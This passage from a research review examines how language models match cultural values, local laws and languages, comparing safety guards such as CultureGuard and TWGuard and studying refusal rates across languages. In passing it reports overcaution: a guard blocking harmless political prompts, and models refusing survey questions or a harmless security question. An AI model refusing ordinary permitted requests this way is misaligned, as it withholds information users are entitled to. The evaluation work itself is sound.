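Naming the United States in the prompt moved GPT-5's scores further from those of the United States, mainly because its indulgence score rose to 108 on a scale meant to stop at 100. Modest changes in the answers can produce such jumps, because a one-point change in the average answer to one question, on a five-point scale, moves the dimension's score by 25 to 40 points.

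### OpenAI's models up to 2024

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of cultural prompting, and a later version extended it to GPT-4o. The researchers asked five OpenAI models the ten map questions. With no country in the prompt, all five gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country, and did this for 107 countries and territories.

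The prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71.0% of the countries and territories. It brought GPT-4-turbo closer to 81.3%. These shares don't measure how much closer each model moved. GPT-3 moved closer to 80.4% of the countries and territories, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

Results varied widely by country. Naming the country in the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 but raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. The model's default answers were already close to Finland's, so the prompt could improve them very little, but that doesn't explain why it made them so much worse. The distance also rose for Taiwan, which was not close to the default, from 2.40 to 3.94. On this evidence, the home-care service should name the country in Jordan and leave it out in Finland, but it could not have known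 this without the survey data.

### Asking the model to reason like an anthropologist

A country's point on a map doesn't show how well a model represents particular people. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared models with individual respondents from Egypt and the United States. The study used 30 questions from the World Values Survey and 303 personas from each country, matched on sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The prompt described one persona and told the model to answer from that person's perspective.

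Their "hard" score is the share of answers identical to the real person's. The "soft" score gives partial credit when a question has $k$ ordered options, the person chose $y$ and the model chose $\hat{y}$:

$$\text{soft} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{k - 1}$$

If a respondent picked 1 on a four-point scale and the model picked 2, the model gets no hard credit but two thirds of the soft credit.

All four models matched the Americans better than the Egyptians, and they did worse on people from lower social classes and people with less education. AlKhamissi and colleagues responded with anthropological prompting, modelled on anthropologists' long fieldwork in the communities they study. They explain to the model how insiders and outsiders see a culture differently, then ask it to consider the persona's social and economic background, values, experiences, time and place before it answers.

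In a test of this on GPT-3.5 with English prompts and Egyptian personas, the soft score rose from 0.4834 to 0.5102 and the hard score from 0.2443 to 0.2838, or about four more exact matches per 100 answers. Scores also became more even across social classes and education levels.

These gains are modest, and the anthropology may not have caused them. The ordinary prompt asked only for the number of an answer, while the new one let the model reason first, and reasoning of any kind might have helped. But the ordinary method had the advantage of a majority vote over five answers, while the new one used a single answer. In another test by AlKhamissi and colleagues, asking GPT-3.5 the questions in Arabic instead of English improved its match with Egyptians by a similar amount (from 47.08% to 50.15% on the soft score). The study covered only two countries.

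### What happened with newer models

In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on Hofstede's survey. They asked each model to complete it 50 times without a country in the prompt and 50 times for each of six countries. These are the distances added up over all eight models:

| Country | Not named in the prompt | Named in the prompt | Change |
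|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,275.93 | 991.45 | −22.3% |
| Japan | 1,675.41 | 1,355.34 | −19.1% |
| China | 1,676.56 | 1,387.84 | −17.2% |
| United States | 1,027.74 | 892.13 | −13.2% |
| Iran | 1,128.68 | 1,168.59 | +3.5% |
| France | 1,310.12 | 1,488.70 | +13.6% |

Over all countries and models, the distance fell by 10%. The total distance fell for seven of the eight models, by between 3.6% (GPT-4.1) and 24.5% (Mistral Large), but rose by 37.6% for Llama 3.1. Luther and Brown report larger improvements for individual models because they divide by the new total instead of the original one. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's distance fell from 1,037.01 to 792.42, a drop of 23.6%, but they report 30.87%.

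GPT-5 barely improved for the United States, moving from 87.13 to 82.83. The most surprising failure was France. With the French prompt, every model's answers were closer to the United States than to France, and five of the eight models were even closer to the United States than they were with the American prompt. This may be because the models portrayed the French as more relaxed about rules and fonder of pleasure than French respondents were. Hofstede's survey gives France 86 for uncertainty avoidance and 48 for indulgence, but the models playing French people averaged about 49 and 79.

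The effect of naming a country also depended on the language of the prompt. In the study of DeepSeek and GPT models, Luther and Brown found that country prompts reduced the combined distance to the United States and China by 18.7% in English but by only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese. The English figure combines a 29.8% reduction in the distance to China when the prompt named China with a 4.2% increase in the distance to the United States when it named the United States.

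Naming China in a Chinese prompt had a small effect partly because switching from English to Chinese, with no country named, had already reduced the models' distance to China by 15.2%. But the models were still further from China when a Chinese prompt named it (1,059) than when an English prompt did (947.75), so a developer who writes the prompt in the customers' own language won't necessarily get the best match. A model's country of origin doesn't guarantee a close match either, since both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under every prompt.

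### Letting software write the prompt

The prompts in these studies may have been badly written. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) used software to search for better ones. A second language model proposed instructions, and the software tried them on a set of countries and kept the one with the smallest average distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The researchers then tested that instruction on countries not used in the search.

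| Model | No country | Handwritten country prompt | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The best optimiser did better than the handwritten prompt "You are a citizen of X" on four of the five models, but worse on Llama 3.3. It also needed a capable model to propose the instructions. When a one-billion-parameter model proposed them, the results were worse than with the handwritten prompt on three of the five models.

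Some optimised prompts reduced the average distance between the model and the countries tested but increased it for particular countries or regions, because the search looked only for the lowest average. If a prompt brings a model 4 units closer to Jordan and takes it 0.4 units further from each of eight other countries, the average still improves. The search also used the same ten questions as the final test. The test therefore shows that a prompt can carry over to new countries, but it does not show whether a prompt can carry over to new questions, which matter more to anyone building a product.

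### Stereotypes

A model that moves towards a country's average may be relying on a caricature. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which country prompts led a model to justify its answers with stereotypes. GPT-5's results for Japan in Luther and Brown's *The American Ghost in the Machine* are consistent with this concern. Naming Japan lowered the model's individualism score from 78 to −4 and its indulgence score from 84 to −11, far past Japan's actual scores of 46 and 42. Both scores moved in the right direction, but the model's total distance from Japan's scores hardly changed (255 before, 253 after). Luther and Brown conclude that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 moved too far.

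A defender of cultural prompting can reply that this problem comes from role-play, and that a developer can ask for a prediction instead. Wedgwood and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. One prompt only mentioned the user's country, another asked the model to answer as a person from that country, and a third asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The researchers measured the gap between the model's answer and the country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

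Prediction worked best for three of the four models. It reduced the gap between GPT-5.4's answers and the country's from 0.343 to 0.270, while role-play reduced it only to 0.313 and mentioning the user's country to 0.336. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, prediction and role-play each narrowed the gap by only 0.019. Prediction changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.261 on average but brought them only 0.073 closer to the country's. Gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on democracy and trust in institutions. This pattern is consistent with the models knowing mainly the best-known differences between countries.

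Prediction also suits many products better. The home-care assistant could tell the woman in Jordan what many families there prefer without presenting that preference as its own advice or assuming she shares it. Adding a warning to the prompt might also help. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a prompt that requests widely shared values and includes the words "avoiding stereotypes", though nobody has shown how much such a phrase helps.

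### Disagreement within a country

A country's average can describe a position that few of its people hold. If half the respondents choose the lowest option on a scale and half the highest, the average falls in the middle, which nobody chose. A model that always gave the middle answer would still look perfectly aligned on the map.

Measures based on the full distribution of answers avoid this error, but a single answer can't match a distribution when people disagree. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer from each model for each question, country and prompt. In the divided country above, any single answer is 0.5 away from the real distribution. Part of the gap they report therefore comes from disagreement among people, and no prompt that produces one answer can remove it.

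The best reply is to stop simulating an "average person". AlKhamissi and colleagues matched models against individuals because they reject the idea of a single Egyptian type. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) simulates surveys with personas based on values rather than on country alone. This could make simulated surveys more realistic, but it is less useful for an assistant that has to give one person one answer, because the developer still has to decide whose values to use.

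Matching the national spread of answers on every question isn't enough, because a model could still combine those answers in ways that real people rarely do. In a real population, a person's view of religion helps to predict their view of abortion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) observes that earlier studies ignored such correlations and proposes a measure that includes them.

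### Unstable answers

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten map questions to 12 models in neutral, friendly and combative tones, without naming a country. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, far more than the 0.85 units that GPT-4o gained on average when Tao and colleagues named the country. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, but these only swapped phrases such as "average human being" and "typical person", so they would not have revealed an effect of tone.

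Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator adds the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, and its denominator is the spread between different models' average answers. For example, if a model's answers vary by 0.5 between runs and by 1.0 between wordings, and the models' averages differ by 1.2, the ratio is 1.25, so the noise is larger than the differences the test is meant to detect. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some questions, such as those on homosexuality and abortion.

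GPT-5's results for the United States are just as troubling, because Luther and Brown's two studies conflict. With the same system prompt, naming the country slightly reduced GPT-5's distance from it in the first study (from 87.13 to 82.83) but greatly increased it in the second (from 76.75 to 120.75). The studies used different constants in Hofstede's formulas, but this doesn't explain the conflict, since the second study's distance still rises from about 61 to 105 with the first study's constants. The second study collected only 20 completed surveys per prompt instead of 50, and both studies set the models to give highly varied answers.

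*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that models were less consistent than repeated samples of real survey respondents, particularly in languages other than English. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questions whether cultural alignment is a stable property of a model rather than a product of how researchers write the prompt.

This last conclusion seems too strong. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place leaned Western, falling in the self-expression half of the map. Their ratio also tests whether a survey can distinguish one model from another, which is harder than distinguishing a model from Jordan. GPT-4o moved 3.74 units closer to Jordan, more than the largest shift caused by tone, so effects this large are probably more than noise. Small differences, such as GPT-5's gain of 4.3 points on the United States, should not count as evidence until someone reproduces them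 with several tones and many runs.

### Survey answers and behaviour

Even a reliable survey result might be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but warn against assuming the same of language models. The usual test widens the gap between survey answers and behaviour because the model must reply with a single number and no explanation. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* notes that results from one-token answers may not carry over to longer text. Eren and colleagues say that a smaller distance on a two-dimensional map does not necessarily mean culturally appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing or long conversations.

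The map's two axes also capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. None of those questions is about caring for an elderly parent, so GPT-4o's distance of 0.36 from Jordan is poor evidence of how it would advise someone there on that subject.

Unlike realistic tests, surveys provide a known human answer from a large sample in each country, so researchers who replace them with conversations need another standard for a good answer. *Multilingual != Multicultural* tries to combine the advantages of both methods. It uses prompts closer to ordinary use, which leave the model to infer the country from the language, and has another model turn the responses into positions that researchers can compare with survey data. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gives models questionnaire items and questions about concrete situations under the same cultural prompts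 to check whether the answers agree. For the home-care service, a more direct test would be to collect the assistant's advice about the woman's father with and without Jordan in the prompt, and ask Jordanian families which they would rather receive.

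## Do safety methods follow local norms, laws and languages?

Families can reasonably disagree about where an elderly father should live, and a survey of values shows only which way opinion in a country leans. Other questions the home-care assistant handles abroad have more definite answers, set by law, custom or the usual meaning of a word. The assistant can get these wrong in three ways.

An assistant may misread the local language. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of the Mandarin word *xífù*, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. If a Taiwanese user asks the assistant to phone his *xífù*, meaning his daughter-in-law, it may call his wife instead.

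An AI assistant may lack information about local norms. For example, a green hat is a harmless present in many countries but an offensive one in China, where it suggests that the recipient's partner is unfaithful. An assistant without this information might recommend one for the birthday of a client in China.

An assistant may also describe a local norm correctly but apply a different one when giving advice. For example, when asked directly, it might explain that visitors take off their shoes in many East Asian homes, but still tell a new care worker in Japan to keep her outdoor shoes on during a home visit because that is the usual advice elsewhere.

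A wrong answer doesn't show which of these happened, and the repairs are different.

### A test of local rules

In *SAFEWORLD*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models notice local norms and laws when a user doesn't mention them. They asked GPT-4-turbo for 100 rules for each of the 50 most populous countries, extended the list to regions and ethnic groups, and had software and local annotators check it. GPT-4-turbo then turned the rules into everyday scenarios, each with a question. The test has 2,342 queries covering 50 countries and 439 regions or groups (493 elsewhere in the paper).

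Each query calls for one of four kinds of response. If the scenario names a place and breaks one of its rules, the model should point that out. If the scenario names no place, the model should cover the main places where the behaviour would cause trouble. If nothing is wrong, the model should help. If the user wants to compare two cultures or legal systems, or to impose one group's rules on another, the model should decline.

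One of the three measures is the share of responses of the right kind. Another compares the set of rules that an answer mentions, $K$, with the set it should have mentioned, $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|K \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \frac{|K \cap G|}{|K|}$$

The last measure, factuality, is the share of the rules in $K$ that a model with web search can confirm. Suppose a user plans to give a Chinese friend a green hat, and the answer mentions four customs about presents, including the right one. Coverage is 1, but faithfulness is 0.25. If the model can confirm three of the four customs, factuality is 0.75.

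| Model and prompt | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.560 | 0.268 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4-turbo, guidance in system prompt | 0.420 | 0.163 | 0.648 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4-turbo, guidance in user's message | 0.321 | 0.130 | 0.615 | 0.282 |
| GPT-4-turbo, retrieved rules | 0.407 | 0.168 | 0.653 | 0.288 |
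| GPT-4-turbo, correct rules supplied | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.332 |
| SafeWorldLM (trained, 7B) | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 0.473 |

Guidance to consider regional differences helped a little when it was in the system prompt but hurt when it was in the user's message. The rules came from GPT-4-turbo itself, so ignorance can't be the main reason for its low scores. Even with the correct rules in its prompt, it covered only about half of them. This is good evidence that a model can know a norm without applying it.

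The scores for the right kind of response are harder to interpret, because the four kinds are partly a convention of the test and an untrained model has no information about that convention. If every query counts equally, a system that always helped without any warning would score about 0.31, higher than GPT-4-turbo scored with any prompt except the one containing the correct rules.

Yin and colleagues trained SafeWorldLM on 45,746 pairs of good and bad answers. Each bad answer either cited the right rule but gave the wrong kind of response, or cited a wrong rule. They left out training queries based on rules in the test, so the model could not have memorised the answers. SafeWorldLM beat GPT-4o on all four scores, and evaluators from nine countries also preferred it, giving it an 18–20% higher winning rate for helpfulness and harmlessness.

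However, SafeWorldLM scores only slightly higher than GPT-4o on faithfulness, and lower than GPT-4-turbo. Dividing coverage by faithfulness gives a rough count of the rules a model mentions for each rule it should mention. The result is about 3.5 for SafeWorldLM and 2.3 for GPT-4-turbo. Some of SafeWorldLM's better coverage may therefore come from mentioning more rules, which users could find tiresome. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

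### Looking up the rule

If a model lacks a rule, a developer can supply it. *Align on the Fly* (2023) describes OPO, a system that looks up rules for every request. Its collection has 957,778 rules, and all but about 4,000 are Chinese laws and regulations. The rest come from school textbooks on morality, the guidelines of 57 companies and associations, and a database of social norms.

An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, OPO converts it the same way, finds the $k$ rules with the closest numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. When a law changes, the operator edits one entry without retraining anything. *Align on the Fly* reports tests of 15 models on 5,122 multiple-choice questions about law and morality. Most models did better with the retrieved rules.

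Those questions are close to ideal for retrieval. An exam question about law makes it obvious that a rule applies, and GPT-4 generated 675 of the questions from rules in the collection, so the right rule for those was certain to be there. By contrast, someone who asks for birthday ideas may not mention customs. In SafeWorld, where the rule is often implicit, retrieval raised GPT-4-turbo's coverage from 0.380 to 0.407. That is about a fifth of the gain from supplying the correct rules, even though the system searched SafeWorld's own collection.

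Retrieval may also return a rule that is similar to the question but doesn't apply. OPO's collection includes the financial company S&P Global's policy on when staff may accept gifts. A search based on a care worker's question about a client's gift could easily return that policy, though it doesn't apply to anyone at the home-care service. Retrieval also can't find a custom that nobody has written down, or make a model follow the right rule after reading it.

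### One guard for nine languages

Chu and colleagues note that a chatbot can answer a sensitive request by neutrally explaining several views, but a guard model usually has to classify it as safe or unsafe, so the guard has less room for error. Most guards were also trained mainly on English examples.

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, converted an English safety dataset into training data for nine languages without hiring annotators in each country. Their pipeline has four stages:

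1. A language model picks out the examples that are tied to a particular culture.
2. Another model rewrites these for the target culture, still in English. It changes names, food, festivals and places but keeps the intent. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and the pipeline keeps it only if the verdict matches the original label.
3. Google Translate converts the text into the target language.
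4. A filter translates the text back into English and discards it if a guard's verdict has changed. Another model checks the quality of the translation.

The team, at NVIDIA, added synthetic jailbreaks and used the resulting 386,661 examples to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model. These are the F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts on the project's own test:

| Language | English-only guard | Trained on translations | With cultural adaptation | Final guard |
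|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.26 | 86.58 | 86.77 | 86.50 |
| Arabic | 56.53 | 84.09 | 84.20 | 84.77 |
| German | 65.84 | 85.44 | 85.84 | 85.33 |
| Spanish | 69.15 | 85.35 | 85.63 | 84.92 |
| French | 64.44 | 85.91 | 86.04 | 85.46 |
| Hindi | 59.03 | 83.46 | 84.55 | 84.12 |
| Japanese | 50.00 | 85.17 | 86.30 | 85.44 |
| Thai | 58.38 | 83.27 | 84.82 | 84.07 |
| Chinese | 65.63 | 84.34 | 86.04 | 85.77 |
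| **Average** | **63.92** | **84.84** | **85.58** | **85.15** |

Translation produced nearly all of the improvement, both on this dataset and on the average over it and five outside datasets. That average rose from 64.22 to 81.69 with translated data, to 82.78 with cultural adaptation and to 84.17 for the final guard. Cultural adaptation added little even on prompts tied to a particular culture, where it should matter most. It raised the score on those prompts from 92.97 to 94.84, while PolyGuard, a rival that relies on translated data without such adaptation, scored 95.13.

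Adaptation was unlikely to achieve more, because the pipeline discards any example whose label changes when it is moved to another culture, and those are the cases in which local standards differ. The guard therefore learns to recognise the same harms under local names and references. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of categories may miss harms specific to one culture.

The even scores across languages may also overstate the guard's performance, since the test data went through the same kind of pipeline as the training data. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts translated and labelled by hand, the final guard scored 96.17 in English but 88.94 in Arabic and 83.95 in Thai.

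Still, misreading seems the easiest of the three problems to reduce. When Joshi and colleagues trained on four languages instead of two, the average score for prompts in 17 languages rose from 79.13 to 84.30. Training on twelve languages added only about one more point.

### A guard for Taiwan

Chu and colleagues at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom started from local text instead of translations. They took prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular discussion board. Automatic tools selected prompts for review, and at least two people labelled each one selected. Unsafe prompts were scarce, so the team had a model without the usual refusals write unsafe variants of harmless ones, which people also checked. These variants make up 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts. The team then fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B on 16,267 prompts and tested it on 665 others.

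| | Llama-Guard-3-8B | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts caught (of 133) | 75 (56.4%) | 125 (94.0%) |
| Harmless prompts blocked (of 532) | 14 (2.6%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 |

About 69% of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard missed imitated a local style of "gossip" question. These questions look like requests for information but often imply an insult, which a literal reading misses.

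Qwen3Guard made the opposite mistake. In strict mode it blocked 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them on political subjects. One was a request for a neutral speech about the war in Ukraine in the role of Taiwan's president. Chu and colleagues treat this as ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan, though it is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places. Qwen3Guard probably applied a standard from elsewhere rather than misreading the request.

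TWGuard also had a higher F1 than the final CultureGuard model, which was trained on more than twice as many Mandarin examples. But the test favoured TWGuard, because its training and test prompts came from the same pool and followed the same labelling rules. The guards in *AdaGuard*'s comparison lost at least 16 points when they were evaluated on another developer's test. Chu and colleagues also took their harmless prompts from those that automatic tools had rated low in toxicity, which makes false alarms less likely.

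TWGuard also scored higher than Llama Guard on ToxicChat, an outside test, with an F1 of 0.645 compared with a published 0.538. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts, none of them machine-written variants, still reached an F1 of 0.956 on the Taiwanese test and blocked 1.7% of harmless prompts. A small country, or a company entering one, could realistically collect that many prompts.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

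A low safety score in Thai could mean that the model is weak, that Thai is difficult for models in general, or that a few prompts cause trouble in Thai. Zhang, Patel and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) using item response theory, which exam designers use to tell a weak student from a hard question. They gave 16 chat models 315 prompts from a test called MultiJail, each in ten languages, and repeated every request ten times. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations and about 1.9 million responses. The study measures the models' own refusals, without a separate guard.

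Whether model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ depends on the model's strength in that language, $s_{jL}$, and the prompt's difficulty in that language, $d_{iL}$:

$$s_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad d_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (s_{jL} - d_{iL})}}$$

The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty combines $\beta_i$, which is how hard the prompt is in English, $\gamma_L$, which is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, and $\tau_{iL}$, which is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

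A model with strength $\theta = 2$ has an 88% probability of responding safely in English to a prompt with $\alpha = 1$ and difficulty $\beta = 0$. Suppose that in Swahili the model is 0.3 weaker, the language adds 0.2 to the difficulty, and this prompt adds another 0.5. The model's strength is then 1.7 and the difficulty 0.7, so the difference falls from 2 to 1 and the probability to 73%. Without the prompt's extra 0.5, the probability would be 82%.

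If every prompt became harder in Swahili, the equation alone could not determine whether to raise $\gamma$ or every $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. They also assumed most other prompts have only a small gap.

They do not divide failures into shares for the model, the language and the prompt. The best indication comes from a test in which they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

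| Information used for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language only | 0.529 |
| Model only | 0.701 |
| Prompt and language | 0.894 |
| Full equation without $\tau$ | 0.887 |
| Full equation | 0.939 |

The prompt is the best predictor of failure, followed by the model, while language alone predicts almost nothing. General factors also explain little of the prompt-specific gaps ($\tau$). Language and type of harm together account for 8.2% of the variation in $\tau$, and translation quality accounts for about 1%. These are shares of the variation in $\tau$, not of all failures.

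Language predicts so little partly because it affects different models in opposite ways. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Removing responses that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so incomprehension alone doesn't explain the gap. Joshi and colleagues found the more familiar pattern, in which English is safer, in most of the open models they tested. For example, Qwen3-8B without reasoning responded safely to 94.5% of harmful prompts in English and 69.3% in Hindi. A developer therefore can't assume that English is a model's safest or least safe language.

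### Translated tests and local tests

MultiJail is a set of translated prompts that people first wrote in English. The translations are meant to keep each request the same, so that any difference in scores comes from the language, but a bad translation can change the request. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check 945 of the translations. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. One Bengali translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm one. A model that answers a mistranslated prompt can be counted as unsafe even though it never received the original request.

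Even a well-translated prompt can be culturally out of place. Some prompts mention the FBI or American social security numbers, which mean little to many users in Thailand or Bangladesh. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps. Other prompts are not clearly harmful in any language. One asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card online, and a model that refuses to answer is counted as safe.

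A locally written test such as TWGuard's includes slang and customs that no translator would add. But its scores are hard to compare with those from another country. If a guard catches 94% of unsafe prompts in Taiwan and 85% in Jordan, the Jordanian prompts may have been harder. SafeWorld is only partly local. It covers local subjects, but GPT-4-turbo proposed the rules and people only checked them, so the test can't cover a custom that GPT-4-turbo had never learned.

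According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing safety test is at once locally written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. As a compromise based on their anchors, tests from different countries could share a small set of prompts that work the same way everywhere and use local material for the rest.

### Should safety standards vary by place?

Better data can reduce errors caused by misreading or missing knowledge, whichever standard a developer prefers. The dispute is over requests that people in two places understand equally well but judge differently. Chu and colleagues mention same-sex marriage, for which the same prompt may have different expected labels in Taiwan and Singapore.

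They argue that regional communities should set their own safety standards instead of "accepting boundaries imposed by dominant languages". A guard built abroad already reflects someone's norms, as Qwen3Guard's false alarms suggest, so leaving it unchanged isn't neutral. Yin and colleagues add that a model that doesn't follow local rules can cause needless conflict and create legal risks for local services. The home-care service has to obey Jordanian law in Jordan, whatever the model's developer thinks of it, and the publisher in CoSApien that serves Arab and Islamic regions has a commercial reason to leave out alcohol.

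Supporters of common minimum standards can point out that many harms are the same everywhere. Joshi and colleagues classify a question about how to rob a house as generic for this reason. A more serious worry is that "local" often means the view of a government or a majority. A guard that treats neutral discussion of same-sex marriage as unsafe could keep a gay user from information he needs, under a standard he had no part in setting. *Align on the Fly* assumes that language models should obey the rules designed for humans. This assumption is reasonable for traffic law but alarming where the law punishes peaceful criticism. Local rules are also easier to evade if users can get looser ones by claiming to be somewhere else.

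Deference to local norms can also go too far. Under SafeWorld's rule, a model should decline to compare legal systems, presumably to prevent one group from judging another. But a couple deciding where to marry needs such a comparison, as does a care company checking whether its Finnish procedures are legal in Jordan.

As a compromise, PACT applies a fixed global policy to critical risks and an operator's policy to everything else. This seems right for the extremes, since few people would let an operator loosen rules on child safety or want a global rule on green hats. It doesn't settle what to do about blasphemy, sexuality or political speech, because people who disagree about those subjects will also disagree about which policy should cover them. And the people who write the global policy may come from only a few countries.

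The guard projects differ less in practice than this dispute suggests. CultureGuard keeps the categories of its English dataset. TWGuard's developers argue for local standards, but they also take their categories from an existing system, Llama Guard, and change how the model applies them to Taiwanese speech. Shared categories work when people agree that hateful content is harmful and differ only over whether a particular joke is hateful. They don't help a community that recognises a harm missing from the list.

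## Does a method built on one model work on another?

A separate guard makes the same decision on a request whichever model it protects, but a prompt works only through the model that receives it. Suppose the home-care service has spent months adjusting its system prompt, and then its supplier retires the model. The service can reuse the prompt with a new model, but it can't assume the prompt will have the same effect. Pan and colleagues list the transfer of prompts between models among the underexplored questions.

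The best evidence that a method can transfer between models comes from query rewriting. Two research teams each trained a rewriter once and then used it, unchanged, to rewrite queries for several other models.

### One rewriter in front of many models

In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023), Cheng, Liu and colleagues built a prompt rewriter, BPO, from four public collections in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. ChatGPT compared the two answers and rewrote the prompt to make an answer like the better one more likely. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat as the rewriter on about 14,400 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. The answers came from several models, so the researchers expected the rewriter to learn what helps models in general.

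They tested it on 732 requests in four sets. Each model answered the original and rewritten versions of each request, and a judge chose the better answer. When GPT-4 was the judge, it could also call a tie. The scores below are the share of comparisons that the rewritten version won minus the share it lost, averaged over the four sets.

| Answering model | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
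| GPT-3.5-turbo | +22.0 | +19.3 |
| GPT-4 | +10.1 | +9.2 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | +12.9 | +8.5 |
| Claude 2 | +8.8 | +7.1 |
| text-bison (Google) | +20.5 | +14.3 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | +17.4 | +10.5 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | +18.1 | +11.7 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | +16.8 | +6.7 |
| Vicuna-7b | +18.5 | +14.4 |
| Vicuna-13b | +13.1 | +12.8 |

Every model did better with the rewriter, according to every judge. The rewriter was made from Llama-2-7b-chat, but that model gained no more than several others, so the rewriter doesn't seem to have been tailored to it. However, the largest gain in each column is more than twice the smallest, and some averages combine very different gains. For example, GPT-4 gained 28 points on one test set and between 2 and 6.3 on the other three.

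Training the rewriter made a large difference. When GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the prompts without special training, its own answers improved by 4.6 points on average, compared with 22.0 for BPO, and they got worse on one of the four sets.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, thought that BPO's training data gave the rewriter no clear idea of what a better prompt is. They wrote a list of principles, such as adding background information, improving the tone or asking the model to decline offensive content. Starting from each of 10,000 instructions, GPT-4 applied one principle at a time, and a search procedure explored the most promising chains of edits. To score a version $x_i$ of the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B wrote three answers to it, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) rated them:

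$$r_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} R(x_0, y_{ij})$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer and $x_0$ is the original instruction. Answers are always rated against $x_0$, so a version that changed the question should score badly. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the best version of each instruction to the worst.

They compared the resulting rewriter, P-Aligner, with BPO on the same four test sets. These are average shares of answers that beat GPT-4o's, calculated from the published results for each set:

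| Answering model | Original request | BPO | P-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.5% | 22.5% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-SimPO | 62.0% | 67.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 4.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL | 14.4% | 15.2% | 24.4% |

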